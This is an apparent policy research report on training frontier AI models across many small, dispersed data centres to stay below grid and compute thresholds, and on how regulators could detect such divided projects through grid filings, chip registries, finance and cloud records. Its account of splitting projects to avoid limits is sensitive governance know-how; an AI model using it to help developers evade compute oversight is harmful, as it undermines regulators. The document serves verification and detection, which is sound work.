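The simplest way to compress an update is to round its entries. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues used 4 bits per entry, instead of the usual 16 or 32, and saw no loss of quality. Douillard, Rush and colleagues later tested lower precisions in a model with 2 billion parameters. Compared with 16-bit updates, 4-bit updates raised the prediction error on unseen text by only 0.09%, but 2-bit updates raised it by 32% and 1-bit updates by 83%. Rounding alone can therefore compress 16-bit updates about fourfold, far short of the 100-fold compression in the example.

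Sites can reduce traffic further by leaving out most of the entries in each update. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divide each update into blocks of 4,096 entries and send only the 64 largest in each block. Each entry sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. This shrinks a block from 131,072 bits, at 32 bits per entry, to 896 bits, which gives the 146-fold compression they report.

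Each site stores what it left out of an update and adds 95% of it to the next one. Small changes in the same direction eventually add up to one large enough to send. This is probably why 2-bit values work here even though they failed in Google's test.

The 146-fold figure is relative to 32-bit numbers, so the same method would compress the 16-bit update in the trillion-parameter example only 73-fold. Sending the compressed update over 250 seconds would require about 0.9 Gbps instead of 0.64.

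The total traffic also depends on how the sites combine their updates. In Covenant-72B's system, every site downloads every other site's update. With 14 sites, each site would need about 0.9 Gbps for uploads but about 11 Gbps for downloads. If the sites instead pass running sums around a ring, they don't have to download every update separately, but the sums are harder to compress because each site picks different entries to send.

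Rahman puts the loss from this level of compression at only 1%. The estimate relies heavily on Covenant-72B, and nobody trained an otherwise identical model without compression for comparison.

### The loss from averaging many copies

Copies also diverge because each one learns from different text, and averaging more of them usually makes the model worse. In the most careful published measurements of this, Charles and colleagues trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four or eight copies, synchronized every 30 steps, and searched for the best settings in each case. They then used the trends to choose settings for models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters.

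The table compares their results with conventional training on the same amount of text. The numbers are differences in loss, the model's prediction error on unseen text, so a positive number means DiLoCo did worse.

| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
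| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

Two copies did slightly better than conventional training once the models were large enough, probably because of DiLoCo's momentum step, which improved the results even with a single copy and nothing to average. Eight copies always did worse, but the gap shrank steadily as the models grew. The gap may not keep shrinking up to the size of frontier models, since the penalty for four copies was slightly higher at 10 billion parameters than at 4 billion.

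The best batch size in the study also roughly doubled between one copy and eight. This is encouraging for dispersed runs because batch size was the weakest assumption in Epoch AI's fibre design.

A 1% increase in the loss matters because developers need a lot of extra computing to reverse it. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from these results that going from one copy to eight is like cutting the training computing by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run with 10,000 copies would need about six times as much computing as a single site to reach the same loss.

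The same rule gives a rough estimate of how slow links would affect the 1,000 MW project. The developer would need more sites to produce an equally good model in the same time, and each added site would add another copy of the model to average.

| Every site below | Sites for 1,000 MW | Computing needed with that many copies | Sites needed after making up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 MW | 14 | 1.7 times | About 25 |
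| 20 MW | 51 | 2.2 times | About 130 |
| 10 MW | 101 | 2.5 times | About 305 |

On this estimate, a developer using slow links does not need a fibre network, but it needs nearly twice as many sites under a 75 MW limit, so it must buy more chips and file more grid requests. It could train for longer instead, but it would then finish later than its competitors.

The table could be too pessimistic. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, about ten times as much text per parameter as Charles and colleagues used. With eight copies, the model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 for conventional training, and 58.8 on image benchmarks, against 58.7. They also found that DiLoCo does relatively better as the amount of text increases. But benchmark scores are noisier than the loss, so a moderate waste of computing could go unnoticed in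 them.

Better ways of averaging may also help. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the changes from different copies of the model point in almost perpendicular directions. The average of 16 changes is only about a quarter as long as each one, so the shared model moves too little. They therefore average the lengths and directions separately. With 16 copies, this raised the average text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the image score from 28.2 to 33.6. Sixteen copies still did slightly worse than eight, though the team expects larger models and more text to reduce the difference.

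### Models limited by each site's memory

In DiLoCo, every site has to hold the whole model. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues count three stored numbers per parameter in ordinary training: the parameter itself and two running averages that guide its next adjustment. At 4 bytes per number, a trillion-parameter model takes 12 terabytes, plus room for the intermediate results of the calculation. DiLoCo adds two more numbers per parameter, but a site can keep most of the added numbers in slower, cheaper memory.

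A rack of 72 GB200 chips has about 13.8 terabytes of fast memory, according to Rahman, so a few racks drawing around 1 MW could hold a trillion-parameter model. A 20 MW site has about 100 racks. Memory would therefore hardly restrict a project whose only aim was to stay below the American grid limits.

Limited memory is a serious restriction for sites with only a few dozen chips. They would have to train a smaller model and compensate with more text. Developers often do this on purpose to some extent, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Beyond that point, additional text improves the model less and less, and the same amount of computing would produce a better model if each site had more memory.

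Several small sites could instead share one copy of the model, with each site holding some of the layers. Epoch AI reports that the company Pluralis Research trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, using a technique that compresses the data passing between layers up to 100-fold. But this data must cross the slow links during every training step, and each crossing adds some error. Under Rahman's cautious assumptions, dividing the layers into eight groups leaves only about 56% of the computing effective.

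### Covenant-72B

The company Covenant AI and the research institute Mila trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, over the internet by combining infrequent synchronization with heavy compression. They used about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could take part without approval. At least 70 participants did so at some point, and each round combined up to 20 updates, averaging 16.9. An automated validator tested whether the updates improved the model before accepting them.

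The sites trained for 20 minutes (30 steps) at a time and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5% of the time computing. The 2024 training run for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, spent about 82% of its time computing, with more than eight minutes of communication after every 38 minutes of training.

The reported connection speeds don't fit these times. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, roughly what a good household connection offers. At their compression rate, one update is about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes. The figures would roughly agree if the limits were in megabytes per second, or about 4 gigabits per second for downloads and 0.9 for uploads. At the stated speeds, the sites would have spent only about 60% of their time computing,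 unless they continued training during the exchange.

The finished model did about as well as some older models of similar size that were trained in single data centers. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 65.5% for K2, a model with 65 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for Llama 2 70B and 82.9% for K2. Both older models were trained on more text.

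Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a controlled comparison, since the models differ in their data and training methods. Llama 2 came out in 2023, and developers have since become much better at choosing training text, so a 2026 model could match it even after losing a good deal of efficiency to slow links.

Covenant-72B was also small. Twenty sites with eight chips each have 160 chips in total, which would draw about 0.4 MW at the power per chip used earlier in this report. The run is good evidence that training over the internet works, but a single building could have housed all the chips without reaching any of the grid limits described so far.

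### Why reinforcement learning tolerates slow links

Reinforcement learning is easier to divide among sites than pretraining, the initial training on text, because much of the work is running the model. Each site receives a copy of the model, has it attempt many tasks and sends back the attempts. A program scores them, and a separate group of chips uses the scores to adjust the model's parameters. The sites that make the attempts don't need to exchange gradients with each other.

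The sites don't need the newest version of the model either. Epoch AI explains that in asynchronous reinforcement learning, the attempts can come from a copy that is 2 to 5 steps out of date. The developer can send out a new version while the sites keep working with the old one.

The attempts are just text, so at 4 bytes per token, a 10,000-token attempt takes up 40 kilobytes. New versions of the model are much larger, but they travel mainly in one direction and can arrive slowly. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter is 8 terabits, which a 2.2 Gbps link can deliver in about an hour.

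The company Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 machines generated attempts, using four times as much computing as the machines that trained the model. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) also consider the post-training stage, which includes reinforcement learning, particularly suitable for slow links. But they note that in one set of tests INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, for unclear reasons. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

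As developers use more of their computing for reinforcement learning, more of a project could run on scattered sites with little loss. A central group of chips still has to update the model, but it could have far fewer chips than the whole project.

### From small runs to the frontier

Rahman identifies Covenant-72B as the largest published training run based on DiLoCo. It used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly one-twentieth of the European compute threshold and one-thousandth of what Grok 4 used in 2025. If the largest runs have since reached 5 × 10^27 FLOP, they use about 10,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B did.

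That gap reflects money more than bandwidth. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organization coordinates several sites, from decentralized training, in which a community contributes the chips and nobody is in charge. Almost all the large runs over the internet have come from companies building community networks, which have far fewer chips than Google or OpenAI. A wealthy developer that wanted to divide a project would already have the chips and would usually prefer faster links, because they waste less computing.

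Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that much larger training runs over the internet were technically feasible. The computing used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI nevertheless doubted that community networks would reach the frontier this decade, because they would struggle to gather enough chips. It based this on earlier volunteer projects such as Folding@home, which at its peak had enough computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

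For a developer that has the chips, the main evidence comes from simulation. Rahman finds that very small sites on household-speed links could together pass the legal compute thresholds. In the simulation, a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about three times as much this way as it would at a centralized site, and returns fall steeply beyond that size.

Rahman counts only effective computing toward these targets, but the laws count every operation, including wasted ones. An inefficient run therefore crosses a legal threshold before its effective computing reaches that level, and its model at that point is weaker than one trained in a single data center with the same number of operations.

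The simulation has to extrapolate far beyond existing experiments. Its main efficiency estimates come from models with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, but Rahman applies them to models 10 to 300 times larger and to as many as 250 times more copies. Averaging many copies usually causes the largest loss, and the size of that loss is among the least certain estimates, ranging from 10% to 85% of the computing.

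Some of the other assumptions favor the developer. Rahman assumes that it has unlimited fresh text, that all its sites finish each round on time and that it can train for up to two years. Rahman also treats Covenant-72B as confirmation that sites on slow links can spend nearly all their time computing, which is doubtful if those links were faster than reported. On the other hand, the estimates don't include gains from better training methods, which several groups are working on. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

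A project that divides its load only to stay below a 75 MW limit faces less uncertainty. It would train 14 to 25 copies of the model, not far from the 16 that researchers have tested. The model would be about a hundred times larger than those tested, but the penalty for averaging has mostly shrunk as models grew. A project with more than a hundred 20 MW sites would go well beyond the experiments in both model size and number of copies, and nobody has shown that it would produce a competitive model.

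## Matching filings to find a divided project

Grid planners already try to work out which requests belong together, usually because one data center can appear in several places and make demand look too high. A divided project appears as several unrelated data centers, which makes the largest projects look smaller than they are. Analysts need much the same records to find duplicates and divided projects, and some of the measures that regulators have adopted against duplicates would help with both.

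### One project, several requests

Developers who shop around for power withdraw their other requests once one succeeds, according to the trade publication RTO Insider. The data center company Flexential often talks with several power providers at once to see which request will succeed first, according to Latitude Media's *Phantom data centers are flooding the load queue*. The Berkeley economist Severin Borenstein said in August 2026 that developers do this routinely, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026).

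In a letter to the state's regulators, the governor of Texas put the requests before ERCOT at about 474 gigawatts (GW), more than five times the grid's record peak demand (Abbott, 2026). ERCOT's chart from nine months earlier implied about 265 GW. The Texas queue holds about 1,800 projects, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. Nationwide, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie counted 1,066 GW, about 83% of US utility-scale generating capacity, according to Techstrong IT.

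Nobody knows how much of this is duplication. Techstrong IT mentions reports that roughly half of the applications in PJM's region, and a far smaller share in Texas, represent credible projects. But an application can also lack credibility because the developer has no money or no customer, so these figures don't measure duplication.

A company that requests 70 MW from each of fourteen utilities could be shopping around for a single 70 MW site or building a 980 MW project in pieces. The applications might look identical in both cases. But a company that is shopping around withdraws its other requests once it has a connection, while a company with a divided project goes on to sign contracts and order equipment for every site.

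### What the Texas disclosure rule covers

Texas has the most explicit rule against duplicate requests. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* requires a large-load customer to tell its utility whether it is pursuing a "substantially similar request" elsewhere in the state. The duty applies only if approval of the other request would lead the customer to withdraw, delay or materially change this one.

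ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) contains the rules that the state's utility commission approved in June. Under these rules, a change is material if it delays full demand by a year or more, alters peak demand by 20% or more, or moves the connection point. The customer must give the other request's location, peak demand, timing, utility and, if it has one, ERCOT serial number. The customer must also swear before a notary that the information is complete.

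The rule works well for duplicate requests but mostly misses divided projects. A developer that needs all fourteen sites wants every request to succeed, so it can truthfully say that approval of one would not lead it to withdraw the others. The standards also apply only to large loads, so they don't cover pieces below the size threshold, whatever the developer's plans. The law sets that threshold at 75 MW unless the commission finds that a lower one is necessary.

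Extra requests are an exception that could matter in practice. A developer that needs fourteen sites will probably apply for more, because some requests will fail or take too long. The extra requests are true alternatives, so the developer would have to disclose any above the threshold. A utility could then learn that its customer was looking for sites elsewhere, but not how many it meant to keep.

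As enacted, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* applies this duty only to similar requests in Texas, although an earlier version covered those "inside or outside this state". Customers may also anonymize competitively sensitive details, which could include the names an analyst would want to match.

The question would be much more useful for verification with a small change. The utility could ask for every other large computing load that the applicant, its affiliates or its main customer has requested, whether or not the requests depend on one another. That would reveal both duplicates and divided projects. Large cloud companies may have dozens of requests open at a time, so they would probably object to the extra paperwork. ERCOT's *PGRR Comments* (2026) includes a request from one party for narrower disclosure under the draft rules, including limits on the sensitive information that ERCOT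 could request.

### Land, money and joint studies

The other remedies make duplicate filings expensive. Senate Bill 6 requires large-load customers to show that they control the land, through ownership, a lease or another legal interest. A developer that files in four places therefore needs rights to four pieces of land, three of which it doesn't expect to use. A divided project needs all of its sites anyway, so its developer can easily meet the requirement. An analyst can still compare the landowner, tenant and date on the deed or lease with those in other filings.

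Financial requirements work in a similar way. Senate Bill 6 sets a study fee of at least $100,000 and requires a financial commitment toward new transmission. Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections* describes a draft rule with a charge of $50,000 per megawatt. At that rate, a company that files one 500 MW project in four places would have to commit $100 million instead of $25 million. The charge for a 1,000 MW project would be $50 million whether it has one site or five, because the charge depends on total megawatts. It therefore discourages duplicate filings but gives a developer no reason to avoid splitting a project. If the sites are under 75 MW, the state charge doesn't apply at all.

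Financial screening helps indirectly by removing requests for data centers that will never be built. AEP Ohio cut its list of pending data centers by nearly 30% in October 2025 by removing developers it considered too weak financially, according to GlobeSt's *Phantom Data Centers Throw US Energy Planning Into Disarray* (2025). A company that could afford a large divided project would pass this screening, and an analyst would have fewer other requests to search.

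Joint studies are the most ambitious remedy. Texas utilities used to study each large load separately, which ERCOT reports led to repeated restudies, a growing backlog and trouble coordinating between utilities. ERCOT is now running Batch Zero, a one-time study of qualifying large loads across its whole system, and plans regular batches afterward. The study puts requests from many utilities into one model at the same time and in a common format, which is very useful for matching them. It would also show whether several neighboring loads together overload a line. However, it wouldn't by itself show that two distant sites are related, because common ownership doesn't affect how electricity flows. Batch Zero also covers only loads of 75 MW or more.

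A Texas forecasting rule may cover smaller loads. Senate Bill 6 directs the commission to set criteria for including large loads "of any peak demand" in ERCOT's forecasts. A presentation by the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) lists the evidence it had in mind for excluding phantom projects, including financial commitments, site control and disclosure of duplicate requests. If utilities have to collect this evidence before counting smaller loads in a forecast, ERCOT could have some basis for matching those loads too.

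### Who holds the records

US banks report large cash transactions to a single federal agency, which can compare deposits at different banks. No equivalent agency collects grid requests. The table shows what each type of organization would normally know about a data center too small for a large-load study.

| Organization | What it has | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Local utility | The request, contract, payments and meter readings | Requests to other utilities |
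| Regional grid operator | Model data or survey answers on some sites | Contracts, and anything outside its region |
| State commission | Utility tariffs, some special contracts, and data it orders utilities to provide | Requests in other states |
| FERC | Grid operators' tariffs and the rules for large loads | Individual requests to local utilities |
| NERC | Reliability assessments and reports on grid disturbances | A register of data center owners |

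It is unclear who has authority over the standards for connecting large loads. ESIG (2026), a guide from an association of grid engineers, notes that this was already the case but caused few significant problems in the past. FERC's June orders would put some information about large loads in public databases, but mainly about loads above each operator's limit.

A developer with fourteen small sites in five states could therefore leave a complete set of records without any organization having more than a few of them. To see the whole project, somebody would have to collect the records from every organization that holds them, and no American agency now does this for data centers below the size limits.

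Texas comes closest because one operator, ERCOT, runs most of the state's grid under one state commission. Senate Bill 6 also requires a procedure to give ERCOT access to the information that utilities collect under the new standards.

### The Texas audit

On August 3, 2026, Abbott ordered the commission and ERCOT to audit all the data centers moving through the connection process before letting any more proceed. In his letter, he complained that some data centers had not complied with a state survey of their water and power use. He asked for each project's electricity and water needs, public subsidies, effects on neighbors, and "ownership and controlling interests". The letter doesn't define a controlling interest.

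ERCOT responded with two reviews, which it described to the commission in August (ERCOT, 2026). One checks whether loads of 75 MW or more qualify for Batch Zero. The other, the Community Impact Review, also covers "medium" loads, from 25 MW up to 75 MW. An April snapshot listed 157 medium data centers and cryptocurrency mines with a total demand of about 8,766 MW. The law firm Pillsbury puts the loads of 75 MW or more at about 250 to 300 projects and 200 GW. The two groups total more than 400 projects, which agrees with the number in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026).

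The review of large loads goes well beyond a questionnaire. Depending on the type of load, ERCOT can ask for:

- leases, deeds and site designs
- purchase orders for equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive
- contracts with the builder and the substation contractor
- organizational charts and ownership documents, if the applicant relies on an affiliate
- a binding contract with the final customer, if the developer won't use the power itself

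The last item would reveal the AI company behind a leased building. ERCOT can also inspect sites that expect power before April 2027, and the companies have to swear to their answers.

According to ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page, an applicant submits an affiliate form for each affiliate it relies on to meet the eligibility criteria. A sister company with its own request in another county wouldn't appear on a form unless the applicant needed its money or land, though an organizational chart might show it.

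Less of this reaches the medium loads, which matter most here. They don't go through the Batch Zero verification and can still connect under their utilities' ordinary procedures while ERCOT holds up the larger data centers. ERCOT planned to name, in a confidential version of its report, any loads that failed to respond. Both reports are due on December 10, 2026. Finding divided projects isn't a stated purpose of either review, but if the answers on ownership are good, ERCOT will have most of what it needs to look for them among sites of 25 MW or more.

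### Linking the requests

A verifier with access to such records could collect the requests in a common format, link those that seem to belong together, add up the load in each group, and investigate the groups large enough to matter.

Collecting the records would take a lot of work. ERCOT reviewed 290 of the technical models that developers submit to show how their loads will behave, and found only about 18% acceptable the first time. The verifier would also have to trace each applicant to its ultimate parent and record the main customer separately. It would need to set aside duplicates, or at least mark them as possible alternatives so that it didn't add their megawatts together.

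The linking step compares requests in pairs. Two requests might share an owner, a final customer, a lender or a builder. They might also have similar construction dates, or equipment orders with the same supplier and delivery schedule. Each shared feature makes a link more likely, but a shared parent company is much stronger evidence than a shared builder, because half the data centers in a region might use the same few builders while very few would have the same parent company.

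An invented example shows how strong the evidence has to be. Suppose that 14 of 2,000 requests belong to one divided project. The 2,000 requests form 1,999,000 pairs, and only 91 of those consist of two sites from the project, so the odds that a random pair is linked are about 1 to 22,000. Now suppose the verifier has these figures:

| Shared feature | Pairs from the project | Other pairs | Increase in the odds |
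|---|---|---|---|
| Same builder | 60% | 10% | 6 times |
| Start dates in the same quarter | 50% | 12.5% | 4 times |
| Same final customer | 80% | 0.5% | 160 times |
| Same parent company | 70% | 0.2% | 350 times |

If two requests share a builder, a starting quarter and a customer, the odds that both belong to the project rise by a factor of 6 × 4 × 160 = 3,840, but the probability is still only about 15%. If they also share a parent company, it is about 98%. Multiplying the factors is valid only if the features are independent. They wouldn't quite be, since a company often uses the same builder for unrelated sites, so the true probabilities would be lower.

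Ownership and customer records are far more useful for matching filings than builders or dates, but small requests are least likely to include them. A rule requiring these records from every data center above, say, 10 MW would help more than any improvement in the statistical methods.

The next step is to combine linked pairs of filings into groups. If A shares a lender with B, and B shares a builder with C, a program that joins every linked pair would group all three, even if A and C share nothing. With enough common suppliers, it could group together a large share of the country's data centers. A better method would require each new member to have strong links to several others in its group.

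Adding up the load is easy by comparison. At the rate worked out earlier, 200 MW is enough for about 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, so a verifier looking for runs of that size could ignore any group with a smaller total load. For larger groups, the verifier would start by asking the owner what the sites are for. It could then check the answer by reading the contracts, inspecting a site, or examining chip and staff records.

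### A cluster just below the limit

Even without names, an analyst can use the sizes of the requests to check whether developers are avoiding a limit, as in the comparison suggested earlier for South Korea. Economists use a version of this method to study taxpayers who report income just below a tax threshold.

Suppose a state has a 75 MW limit, and an analyst sorts its requests into bands of 5 MW. The analyst leaves out the bands near the limit, fits a smooth curve to the rest, and estimates that about 20 requests should fall between 70 and 75 MW. There are 38. If requests are independent, a count of 20 typically varies by about 4.5 (the square root of 20), so an excess of 18 is four times the usual variation. Chance alone would produce an excess that large less than once in a thousand cases.

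This would be strong evidence of avoidance, but it wouldn't show which developers were avoiding the limit or why. About 18 of the 38 requests wouldn't be there without the limit, but the count doesn't show which ones. Some developers may only have trimmed an 80 MW plan to 74 MW to skip a study or, in Texas this year, to avoid the pause on larger data centers.

The bands above the limit can help a little to distinguish trimmed projects from split ones. Developers who trim their plans leave a gap just above 75 MW, while those who split a 140 MW campus into two requests leave a gap around 140 MW and add two requests below the limit for each one that disappears. The gap around 140 MW would be hard to see in real data, because large projects are fewer and vary more in size.

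Duplicates can also create a false cluster. If one company files the same 72 MW project with five utilities, it adds five requests to the band that aren't independent. Popular equipment sizes can have the same effect. A good check is to compare places or periods with different limits. If companies are reacting to a limit, the cluster should move when the limit changes, whereas a standard transformer size would produce a cluster everywhere.

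Texas raised its limit for loads beside power plants from 20 MW to 75 MW in December 2025, which allows a before-and-after comparison. If developers were sizing projects to stay under the old limit, requests beside power plants should have clustered just below 20 MW before the change but not after it. ERCOT or the utilities could check this with records they already have.

The published figures on medium loads allow only a crude check. The 157 sites average about 56 MW. If their sizes were spread evenly between 25 and 75 MW, the expected average would be 50 MW, and the average of that many sites would rarely differ from it by more than 2 or 3 MW. The requests therefore seem to skew toward the upper part of the range. The 75 MW limit may be the reason, but a few popular building sizes or duplicates of some larger sites could explain it just as easily. The individual sizes would probably show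 which explanation is right.

### False alarms

Any method for picking out suspicious requests will pick out some innocent ones, and these can outnumber the real ones even if the method is good. To illustrate, take the same 14 linked sites among 2,000 requests. Suppose the method flags 90% of the sites that belong to the project and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

14 × 0.90 ≈ 13 true flags

1,986 × 0.02 ≈ 40 false flags

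Only about a quarter of the 53 flagged requests belong to the divided project. Without that project, the method would still flag about 40. Flags alone are therefore poor evidence that anybody is hiding anything. The table shows how the result changes with the error rates.

| Linked sites flagged | Other requests flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
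| 90% | 2% | 13 | 40 | 24% |
| 90% | 1% | 13 | 20 | 39% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 13 | 4 | 76% |
| 50% | 2% | 7 | 40 | 15% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 7 | 4 | 64% |

Reducing false alarms matters more than catching every site. If a 1,000 MW project is split equally across 14 sites of about 71 MW each, finding only seven would still reveal about 500 MW of it. That is more than enough to justify an investigation, and investigators could then find the rest.

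A second check can remove most of the false flags. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would keep about 11 of the 13 true flags but fewer than one of the 40 false ones. Real checks are never fully independent. A company that uses the same builder everywhere may also use the same bank everywhere, so a second check based on payments could repeat the first one's mistakes. A check based on a different kind of evidence, such as a site inspection, would be less likely to repeat them.

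The 13 true flags should form one strongly linked group, while most of the false ones should appear alone or in pairs. An investigator would look at the large group first and might never need to open the other files.

The workload looks manageable, since 53 is a small number compared with the more than 400 projects Texas set out to survey in under four months. The first step could be a letter asking for the project's owner, main customer and any related sites. An honest company would lose little by answering, as long as its connection wasn't delayed while it waited for a decision.

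### Lawful dispersal, private power and borders

Most of the groups a verifier found would be real and lawful. A search by owner or customer would put the big cloud companies at the top of the list. Matching can show that fourteen sites belong together, but not that they train one model or that anyone has tried to hide the connection.

Lawful groups may become more common. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's electricity customers, told PJM that recent trends made geographically concentrated data centers "less likely and necessary". It had a reason to stress this trend because it was arguing that forecasts for Northern Virginia and central Ohio were too high, but the companies' own plans to link distant sites also suggest the trend is real. Companies could be allowed to declare their networks of sites in advance. A verifier could then check the declarations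 and set those groups aside, which would make an undeclared group of similar size easier to notice.

Confidentiality is a more immediate obstacle. Under Senate Bill 6, a utility may share what customers disclose about similar requests only with the state commission or ERCOT. Customer-specific information that ERCOT obtains from utilities is also exempt from public records requests. These protections have a sound commercial purpose, because a competitor could learn a great deal from a list of planned sites. But they also mean a state or federal agency responsible for AI would need new legal authority to see the records.

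A central office might be able to find divided projects without seeing every company's name. Utilities could replace the names of owners and customers with codes, using the same secret key so that each company had the same code everywhere. The office would receive only the codes, megawatts and dates. It would add up the load for each code and ask for the names only if the total passed a set amount, such as 200 MW. This would protect most companies' plans, but it would work only if utilities had recorded the true owner and customer.

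A grid request may cover only part of a site's load if the site generates some of its own power. ERCOT's new rules address this where a large load and a generator share a connection with a fixed limit on the power they can draw from the grid. In that case, ERCOT records both the limit and the load's full peak demand. Where an operator records only the grid draw, the total for a group of linked filings will be too low. A site that generates all its own power may not file a large-load request, in which case matching filings would not find it.

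Sites in several countries are harder still to match, though one country's filings can reveal part of a project. If half of a 1,000 MW project were in Texas, ERCOT could in principle find a 500 MW group without foreign help. But if each of the fourteen sites were in a different country, every government would see one medium-sized data center with nothing to link it to. Governments would have to exchange owner and customer records to connect the sites through grid filings.

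## Evidence outside the grid filings that ties sites together

Every site needs chips, money, builders and staff, and most need permits, whether or not the developer files a grid request. Other companies and agencies hold records of these, and dividing the project doesn't reduce some of these needs.

| Record | What it can show | New law or hardware needed? | Effect of more sites |
|---|---|---|---|
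| Chip sales and registries | Who bought the chips and, with a registry, who holds them | Sales records exist; a registry needs a law, and location checks need suitable chips | Same total or higher, with more deliveries to trace |
| Finance | Who pays for several sites | Mostly existing powers | Same total or higher, with more payments |
| Cloud company records | How much computing a customer uses, and probably what kind | Records exist; companies need a duty or an agreement to share them | Weaker if the companies don't share |
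| Fibre routes | Which sites have a direct connection | Construction permits exist; leases are usually private | Stronger, because each site needs a link |
| Permits | Address, generators and often the owner | No, but publication varies | More filings, each less noticeable |
| Satellite images | Construction progress and approximate power | No | Weaker, because each site is smaller |
| Staff reports | What a site is for and who runs it | Rewards and legal protection may need a law | Stronger, because more people know |
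| Inspections | The chips, their connections and their work | A legal right to enter | More chances to find one site, but more work to cover all |

### Chips and money

At the power per chip used earlier, a 1,000 MW project needs about 370,000 GB200 chips, equivalent to roughly 930,000 H100s. Splitting the project across fourteen sites doesn't reduce that number, and raises it if slow links waste some of the computing. Rahman therefore considers a chip registry especially effective against dispersed training. Owners would have to report when they acquired, transferred or retired chips, so an analyst could add up each owner's total without first finding the sites.

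Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 tools for monitoring and controlling AI chips by how close they are to working. Governments can already track chip shipments through customs data. A chip registry would take some engineering but no fundamental research. It could start at the factory, since fewer than two dozen facilities made the most advanced types of chip in 2023.

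A registry would be more useful if the chips' locations could be verified. In the leading proposal, a trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes 2 milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 km away, and several servers can narrow the area further. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has security hardware that might support this method. Rahman is more cautious, because chips without suitable firmware can't be upgraded and will remain in use for years.

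Smuggled chips may have no formal records, so neither financial investigators nor supply-chain analysts would see them (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). A registry would therefore work best against a developer that buys its chips legally and conceals only how it uses them.

The cost of a large project also makes it hard to conceal. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates data center size, puts the typical capital cost at $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power. Each of the fourteen sites would therefore cost about $2 billion. Rahman thinks purchases of this size by a private company in a market economy are easy to detect. Investigators could use existing anti-money-laundering methods, including audits of companies they suspect of undisclosed purchases. A government that financed its own project would be much harder to catch this way. So would a large cloud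 company with dozens of lawful projects, because the spending alone wouldn't show which sites worked together.

### Detecting a divided run in cloud records

A developer that rents its chips leaves records with its cloud providers. Heim and colleagues found that providers already hold most of the information needed to estimate how much computing a job uses and whether it is training, without reading the customer's code or data. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to use such information to find training runs that a customer has divided to avoid a compute threshold. They make five assumptions:

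- Fewer than ten cloud providers can support the training of a frontier model.
- Providers can record the hardware, running time, network bandwidth and data traffic of each job.
- Providers verify who their customers are.
- Providers share key facts about large jobs with one another or with a central regulator.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, because a model that takes three years or more will be out of date.

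The method first compares each job's total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between servers with a threshold for each. It classifies a job that reaches all three thresholds as training, and a job that reaches only one or two as potential training. Because small jobs can add up to a large one, the threshold for total operations is lower than the legal limit. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 FLOP for a legal limit of 10^26.

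The method then examines all of one customer's possible training jobs over every period. It adds up jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. It flags the customer if the total reaches the legal limit, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model in a useful time.

Seferis and Fist consider three cases. In the first, a customer divides a run into consecutive jobs, and the method detects this by adding the jobs together. In the second, the jobs run in parallel and exchange updates, which leaves a record of traffic between them. In the third, the customer disguises training as other work. They argue that the disguise can only add activity, so the operations that training needs would still exceed the threshold.

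Seferis and Fist didn't test the method on real or simulated cloud records, so nobody knows how often it would miss a divided run or flag an innocent customer. False alarms could be common. At the rate worked out earlier, a single rack of GB200 chips performs about 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, so nearly every serious AI customer would have jobs that count as potential training. A customer that used 20 MW for 100 days only to run finished models would reach 10^26 FLOP and could be flagged. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections in order to miss fewer real runs, and they expect few companies to operate at this scale.

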